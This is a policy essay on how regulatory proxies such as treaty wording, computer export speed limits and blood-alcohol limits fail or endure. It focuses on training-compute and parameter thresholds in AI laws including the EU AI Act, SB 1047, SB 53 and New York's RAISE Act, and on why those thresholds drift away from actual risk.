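In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons. They presumably feared an attack from space with little or no warning. Soon afterwards it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a weapon that offered much the same advantage without breaking the promise.

The weapon was the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System. An ordinary long-range missile follows a high arc, which radar can detect from far away. The Soviet system instead put its missile on an orbital path and brought it down on the target before it completed an orbit. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a weapon counts as being "in orbit" only after a complete trip round the planet, so the system complied with the treaty. It also evaded the American early-warning network.

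The United States responded to the threat by improving its warning systems until they could detect and track these missiles. The legal gap was closed in 1979, when the Soviets agreed to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles" along with other weapons in space. The earlier treaty's wording had been precise and easy to check, but that didn't help, because the Soviet Union could see exactly how far it could go without violating the treaty.

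A treaty against weapons that make a surprise attack easier would have been closer to the purpose, but probably no one could have enforced it. Both countries already had missiles that passed through space on the way to their targets. Each would have called the other's weapons destabilising, and there was no court that either would obey. Here the realistic alternative to a proxy with loopholes was a longer list of banned weapons, which the two sides eventually agreed on.

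### Overtaken by the technology

The United States has long restricted exports of powerful computers because governments can use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes and plan military operations. In the 1990s the trigger was a machine's speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed a license to send a machine above the limit to countries such as China and Russia. As ordinary computers became faster, Presidents kept raising the limit:

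| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 for most exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for those countries |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, examined these changes repeatedly. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold from 1993 to 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

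Raising the limit could not stop a buyer from linking many cheap computers with a network and dividing a large calculation among them. Each machine was below the limit, so none needed a license. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters built from readily available parts that had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by May 1999, two and a half times the limit set in August 2000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a country the limit applied to. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. Government experts and industry representatives told it that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure that also failed to account for new processor designs.

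Redefining "high performance computer" to include a cluster of ordinary workstations, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* does, would not have helped much. A buyer could still import the workstations separately and connect them after they arrived.

US officials disagreed about how completely clustering had defeated the controls. The State Department thought that clusters had made it impossible to control powerful computers effectively, but a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because without the manufacturer's software people must do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. GAO pointed out in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries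 of concern buy computers they had struggled to build.

The government also updated the number without good evidence about the danger. From 1998, Congress required each increase to come with a report on whether foreign buyers could already get such computers elsewhere, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. Officials concentrated on availability and assessed even that poorly. To justify the increase to 190,000, they used an industry prediction that ten companies would soon be selling a certain kind of server. When GAO checked with the companies in May 2002, it found that only one was producing it.

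GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government hadn't worked out which levels of computing power mattered for which military uses, so even a conscientious official would have struggled to pick the right limit. According to GAO's summary, a Stanford study that influenced the 1996 limits concluded that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly useless. That is a sensible reason for choosing a limit, but it doesn't show how dangerous a 6,000 MTOPS computer might be.

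A direct rule would have banned sales to anyone who meant to use the computer for weapons, and in 1996 the government tried something close to that. For countries such as China and Russia, a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a license only if the buyer was a military organisation or had links to weapons proliferation. Exporters had to find out whether each buyer fit either description. One of GAO's *Export Controls* reports notes that this was particularly hard in China, where civilian and military users could be difficult to tell apart.

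The rule about buyers went wrong almost at once. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and another a military user in China, without a license, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded by bringing back a speed threshold. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above it to a country of concern, and if an agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. A few bad sales don't prove that a rule about buyers can never work, but this one depended on facts that sellers couldn't easily discover and officials couldn't easily check later, since the United States was unable to monitor how buyers in places like China used many of the machines.

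In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It is calculated by multiplying a machine's floating-point operations per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which some supercomputers use, or by 0.3 for ordinary ones. A machine that performs 2 trillion operations a second scores 1.8 with vector processors and 0.6 without them. This focused the controls on unusual hardware, but buyers could still link machines that fell below the new limit. The title of a June 2006 GAO report, listed by LegiStorm, suggests that GAO was still unhappy with the reasons given for the threshold. The United States went back to performance limits in 2022 with its controls on AI chips.

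### A limit that has lasted

The cases above, like those in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, are biased toward failures. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits and audits, and people seldom sue over a definition that causes no trouble. Lawmakers did not fix any of these laws by dropping the proxy altogether, though Congress told financial regulators to do that with credit ratings in 2010.

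The alcohol limit for drivers has been a less contentious proxy. Without a limit, a prosecutor has to prove that alcohol impaired the driver, usually from a police officer's account of swerving, slurred speech or a failed attempt to walk in a straight line, all of which the driver can dispute. With a fixed limit, which in most American states is 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, the prosecutor needs a reliable test result instead. The limit covers some people whose unusually high tolerance lets them drive safely above it, and it misses novices who drive badly after one beer.

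The blood alcohol limit for drivers has lasted for reasons that few technology proxies share. Alcohol affects the body much as it did fifty years ago, so the number doesn't go out of date as the 28,000 MTOPS export limit on computers did. The alcohol limit is also hard to cheat in a way that defeats its purpose. A driver who wants a lower reading has to drink less or wait longer before driving, and both make the roads safer, but computer buyers could stay under the export limit and still get the computing power. The same method doesn't work for every other drug, since the amount of cannabis's main active chemical in a driver's blood, for example, is a poor guide to impairment.

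The effect of the alcohol limit for drivers on deaths is hard to isolate, and the limit's durability doesn't prove that it saves lives. Governments have often introduced or lowered limits while also adding more roadside testing, harsher penalties and publicity campaigns, any of which could reduce drunk driving. Cars and roads were becoming safer too. A fair test would compare similar places that changed the limit at different times while their other policies stayed the same.

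The direct rule against impaired driving was enforceable, though more slowly and with less certainty than a blood-alcohol limit, and American states have kept it. A visibly drunk driver can be guilty of impaired driving with a reading below 0.08. Prosecutors can rely on the reading for the many drivers above the limit, but for the rest they have to prove impairment, which is harder.

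## How compute and parameter thresholds work in AI law

AI laws with a compute threshold rely on a number that developers work out for themselves. For a large language model, they can use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of training text:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

To predict the next token, a computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which is where the 6 comes from.

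A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California and New York's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, put its pretraining at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

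Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average half their top speed, as in that example, the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 20 million chip-hours to train, or 53 days on 16,000 chips.

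Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the EU threshold. Errors of this size matter only for models near a threshold.

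### What a parameter count leaves out

Many developers now build models as a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing component picks a few parts of the network to process each token. Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters uses only 40 billion of them for each token. The formula should then use 40 billion, because the others take almost no computation. The total falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. A law that applied above 100 billion parameters would cover both this version and the one that uses every parameter for each token, even though the second took ten times as much computation to train.

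A parameter count also leaves out how much text the model was trained on. The European Commission's guidelines list the training compute of several unnamed small models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold of one billion parameters would cover only the second model, and a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover only the first.

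This makes a parameter limit fairly easy to avoid, since a developer can train a smaller model on more text. *Legal Considerations* notes that many people consider compute the best of the simple technical measures, partly because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. Compute can still understate what a mixture-of-experts model can do, because parameters that are idle for one token store knowledge the model uses for others. A parameter count is therefore useful as a second indicator, but it would make a poor trigger by itself.

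### The legal definitions

A compute threshold is necessary if a law covers only models that meet it, and sufficient if the law covers every model that meets it. The main AI laws use similar numbers but differ on whether meeting the threshold is necessary or sufficient.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models". It defined them broadly, by risk, but also required "at least tens of billions of parameters", so it excluded a model with 5 billion parameters however dangerous it was. The temporary test for the reporting duty had no parameter threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with more than 10²³ if the data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. Compute alone therefore determined whether a general-purpose model was covered. The Commerce Department proposed a more detailed reporting rule in September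 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order.

The threshold for biology was lower because specialised models can be dangerous with far less computation. But as Pistillo and colleagues observe, it is hard to verify how much biological data a developer used and to decide how much should bring a model under the rule. A developer who used 10²⁴ operations and 40% biological data would probably have been exempt from both thresholds, since 40% is not "primarily" biological.

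Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act uses compute as a proxy for these capabilities, presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results and the number of users.

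The European Commission uses a second, much lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act defines such a model by its ability to do "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard to check. The Commission therefore looks for training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ could be.

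The Commission picked 10²³ FLOP as the lower threshold because an explanatory passage in the Act mentions a billion parameters, and developers typically use about that much compute to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. The threshold is therefore partly a parameter count converted into FLOP.

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

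California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Because the law counts integer operations, a developer cannot avoid it by switching to whole-number arithmetic. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a weather model would not qualify however much compute it used. The law gives developers no procedure for showing that a model above the threshold is harmless. A frontier model's developer faces the heaviest duties only if it also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

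New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition of a frontier model. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, required computing costs above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions neither cost nor distillation.

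A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which found at least 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025. Only a handful were thought to have passed 10²⁶. Sexton adds that the federal government did not regulate the development of frontier models as of May 2026.

### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

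Governor Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. A definition in that bill changed considerably between two versions, while its compute threshold stayed the same.

The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if either of these was true:

- the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- the developer used enough computing power that the model could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024.

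In the final version, a model was covered only if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing had cost more than $100 million. Adding an alternative with "or" can only widen a law's coverage, while adding a condition with "and" can only narrow it. In the May version, compute above 10²⁶ had been enough by itself, and a model could also be covered without it.

Suppose that in 2028 a developer uses better methods to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it performs as well as a 10²⁶ model did in 2024. The May version would cover this model, but the final version would not. The same is true of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $60 million, after chips have become cheaper. The second example would have been unrealistic in 2024. *Legal Considerations* points out that training with more than 10²⁶ operations then cost more than $100 million, so the new cost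 condition initially excluded nobody.

The bill treated fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) similarly. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The final version kept that threshold but also required a cost above $10 million.

The wider May definition was also less certain, because a developer below 10²⁶ would have had to predict its model's performance and decide whether that was close enough to a 2024 model's. The final version depended only on the number of operations and their cost in dollars, which a developer can estimate from its own plans. The legislature gave up some protection against efficient models to make the test easier to apply.

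| Law | Compute test | Role of compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Necessary and sufficient for reporting by general-purpose models | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10²⁶, or similar expected performance | Sufficient | Replaced by the final version |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Necessary | Vetoed September 2024 |
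| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10²⁵ | Presumption | In force |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶, for foundation models | Necessary | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶, for foundation models | Necessary | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### Why regulators like compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets these criteria well, which helps explain why lawmakers keep choosing it even though it is only loosely related to danger.

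A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much computing it will do. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining run starts. At that stage officials can prepare to examine the model but can't test it yet.

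Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, so lawmakers need only one threshold. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but says a test that includes compute is the most suitable option for now.

Outsiders can partly check a developer's figure. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring estimates by both methods, since a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or an omission. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company has records of how many it used and for how long. A model that performs much better than expected from its declared compute is also worth investigating, although its developer may have found a better training method.

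Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, keeping a register of big computing clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. They say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand cloud companies' data. A developer that owns its data centres may have no outside supplier with records to check. These checks are much weaker than a police radar gun, which can measure a driver's speed without the driver's help.

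### What counts as training

The formula at the start of this section describes one training run, but developers do a lot of other computing before a model is finished. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for how much of it to count. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

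Synthetic data is training material that an AI system produces. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. Developers can reasonably object that this is hard to track, since they generate a lot of text that they never use for training and may use the same text for several models. The exception for public data could also become a loophole, because a developer that publishes its synthetic data doesn't have to count the computation used to generate it.

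Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate training data only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Leaving out the search would make the total more than 500 times smaller. They would include it because the moves suited AlphaGo Zero's level of skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. They would leave out the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic text that a developer could reuse elsewhere.

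Failed runs are another point of dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) argues that developers should count all the compute used in a project, including for versions they discard. Developers often train several models and release the best, so the rejected ones helped to produce it. The Commission excludes failed experiments and exploratory research that improve a model only through what people learn from them. Suppose a developer trains three candidates with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases one. Under the paper's approach, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. The Commission would probably count only 6 × 10²⁴, even though it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later rejected. If the developer merged all three candidates into one model, the Commission would count all three runs.

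Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, because measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. Leaving out fine-tuning used to make little difference. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common kind added only about 1% to the compute for Llama 3 405B. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pretraining, mostly to improve its reasoning. California, New York and the EU all count a developer's own fine-tuning.

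Without a separate rule for fine-tuning, a small firm that slightly adjusts another company's large model could become responsible for the whole model. In the EU, a firm that fine-tunes another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 has a similar effect because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

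Distillation probably allows the biggest undercount. A developer can spend a huge amount of computation on a "teacher" model, then use its outputs to train a "student" with far less. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count the teacher as part of the student's development. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs below $6 million, a figure that excluded the cost of training its more powerful teacher, R1. The Commission doesn't count the training of a teacher, though it does count the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

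An invented project shows how much these choices can matter:

| Activity | FLOP | Pretraining only | European Commission | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | Yes |
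| **Total counted** | | **8 × 10²⁴** | **1.1 × 10²⁵** | **3.5 × 10²⁵** |

The same project is below the EU threshold by the first method, just above it by the second and far above it by the third. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but it doesn't mention synthetic data, failed experiments or teacher models. A California developer close to 10²⁶ operations would have to guess how a court would treat them.

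Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles for settling such questions:

1. Count all the computing and technical costs of a project.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that others can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the law.
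7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The second principle is practical because a company that downloads an open model may be unable to find out what resources went into it. However, a developer could release a half-finished model openly, download it again and count only the work done after that. The paper therefore suggests counting resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. The Commission is stricter and generally counts the compute used to train any existing model that a developer builds into a new one.

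The third principle is meant to avoid discouraging safety work. Without it, a developer just below a threshold might skip a round of safety testing to avoid crossing it. But training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more capable, so the principle would give developers an incentive to label ordinary improvements as safety work. The Commission's exemption is narrower and easier to police because it covers tests that only diagnose problems, while training still counts toward the threshold.

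Under the sixth principle, a model would be covered if it passed either the compute or the cost threshold, whereas the final SB 1047 required both. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want either to be enough because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can save money by replacing human-written data, which takes no training compute to produce, with machine-generated data, which takes a lot. If a law required a model to pass both thresholds, a developer could escape it by keeping just one figure low.

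Counting everything closes more loopholes, but it makes compute less of the simple measure that regulators wanted. An official can check one training run against a cloud company's records. To check a whole project, the official must also decide which experiments belonged to it, and even a laboratory may not know if it works on several models at once. That is why the itemised report is probably the most useful of the seven proposals. If a counting rule turned out to have a loophole, officials could recalculate the totals without investigating every project again.

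## Why training compute and risk drift apart, and how firms respond to the line

Agreeing on how to count training compute makes it clear whether a model is above a threshold, but the threshold itself can become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so models below the threshold become more capable. Compute also gets cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold. Some companies design their products to stay just under it.

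### Better algorithms and data

Language models improve partly because developers invent better designs and training methods and use better text. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that these improvements halved the compute needed to reach a set level of performance about every eight months, or cut it almost threefold a year. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time.

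Suppose a legislature adopts a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because a model with some worrying ability takes about that much to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then three years later a developer can reach the same ability with:

**10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is less than 4% of the threshold, and it is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ as well.

Threefold may also be too slow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. (Its author, Anson Ho, adds that the guess might change with what he had for breakfast.) The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to how long a threshold of 10²⁶ lasts:

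| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Other estimates fall across most of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a rate of two- to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold by comparing two families of open models. At the top of the range, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates between 16-fold and 60-fold for recent models. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

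The high figures come partly from a different question. MIRI looks at the least compute used so far to reach a given test score, by any developer and any method, including learning from a stronger model. This is probably the right question for a lawmaker, because a threshold misses a dangerous model no matter how its developer saved compute. But the answer depends on a few models and on test scores that developers can inflate by training for the test. Epoch AI points out that some trend lines drawn this way imply an absurd 30,000-fold fall each year in the compute needed. The lower figures have problems too. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment, and a critic has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

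OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020) but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates from MMLU results that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

The fall may not continue at a steady rate either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes, both of which help large models more than small ones. Developers switched to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and they learned to balance a model's size against the amount of its training text. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper then extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the scales it tested, so the exact figures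 deserve little weight. If the general idea is right, efficiency has risen so fast because developers kept training bigger models, and it would rise more slowly if they stopped. A legislature therefore can't rely on a fixed schedule, such as dividing the threshold by three every January, to keep it in the right place.

### Later training and longer answers

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the newer model ranks lower on the scale that laws use. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on the training that follows pretraining, and did it on a smaller model. Epoch expected that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop.

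Laws can count the later training too, as California and the EU do, but this only partly corrects the problem. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. With those figures, a developer could spend 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 14% more on fine-tuning, for a total of just over 10²⁵, and get a model that performs like one pretrained with up to 1.8 × 10²⁶, more than 17 times the counted total.

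Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that the resulting reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer had been. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that bigger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities. He expected developers to look elsewhere partly because text is finite. He cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion.

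A developer or user can also make a model more capable after training by letting it do more computation for each answer. The model can reason at greater length, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. None of this computation counts toward a training threshold. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with a task that requires a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if it has only one attempt, but one trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP if it can try repeatedly.

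How much extra computation is practical depends on the size of the model. To get the best model from a given amount of training compute, developers increase the parameters and the training text together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training then takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters, while producing one token takes about 2*N*. A model trained this way with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion parameters and needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, round this to 10¹¹ and consider what happens if someone uses 10¹⁴ instead, a thousand times as much.

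A company with millions of users could not afford to do that for every question, but someone who wants a single answer could. A server with eight H100 chips running at half their top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for 40 tokens a second at the higher rate, or a page of text in less than a minute. One machine could therefore handle at least a thousandfold increase. This matters because *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers the reassurance that models might be able to use dangerous amounts of computation while answering only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

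*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the returns to this extra computation level off, and that a model as good as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more of it unless researchers first put in a lot of work. Adding this computation to the legal threshold would create a more basic problem, according to the paper, because whether a model was covered would then depend on how each person used it. A developer can't know that when it plans a training run, and being able to tell in advance was one of the main attractions of counting training compute.

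### Starting from someone else's model

Distilling a large model into a small one can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability and, according to Epoch AI, took only 3% of the compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a developer could stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by training a student model nearly as capable as its teacher. Fenwick adds that the student might still be regulated because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by its tested abilities. California's SB 53 has no such alternative, so it would not cover the same student unless a court decided to count the teacher's training.

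Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse components of existing models, enlarge a small trained model instead of starting from scratch, or use more compute when the model generates answers. They estimate that enlarging a model saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and suggest lower thresholds for models built this way, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU.

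Halving the threshold is the right correction only for a saving of 50%. A developer that saved 76% could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay well under the reduced American threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. A developer that saved 20% would come under the law with a model equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the special threshold has the same problem as the general one, on a smaller scale, and officials would also have to establish how the developer made the model.

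### Dangerous specialists

Specialised biological models can be dangerous even when trained with little compute. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest, so a researcher can try thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective, and other researchers they cite think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

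ESM3 is well below the EU's threshold. Qureshi and colleagues put its training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP and attribute that figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. That must be a mistake, because at six operations per parameter per token, training 1.4 billion parameters on the 771 billion tokens they report takes only 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger figure belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which is available only through a service with safety filters. President Biden's executive order set its threshold for biology at 10²³, so it would have covered the filtered model but not the one that people can copy and run privately.

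Lowering the EU's compute threshold would not bring in either version of ESM3, because neither counts as a general-purpose model. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines look for the ability to generate language, which ESM3 lacks, and give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is not general-purpose.

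### More models above the line

Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU threshold and could not rule out another 22. Most are chatbots from large technology companies, but the list includes one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

In May of that year, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would pass 10²⁶, under three assumptions about investment and competition:

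| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, and leaves out unannounced models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

Cheaper hardware explains part of the growth. Training with 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. If the price of an operation halves roughly every two years, the same run costs about $35 million after three years and $18 million after five. An unchanged law written for a handful of giant companies then applies to many medium-sized ones.

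Whether the threshold covers too many models once those above it have become ordinary depends on what the law is for. Better methods raise ability at every level of compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2029 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ in 2026. If the legislature feared an absolute ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, the ordinary model of 2029 may be more dangerous than any model the law covered when it took effect. The law then covers too many models only if they turn out to be safe for some other reason, such as better safeguards from developers or better defenses in society.

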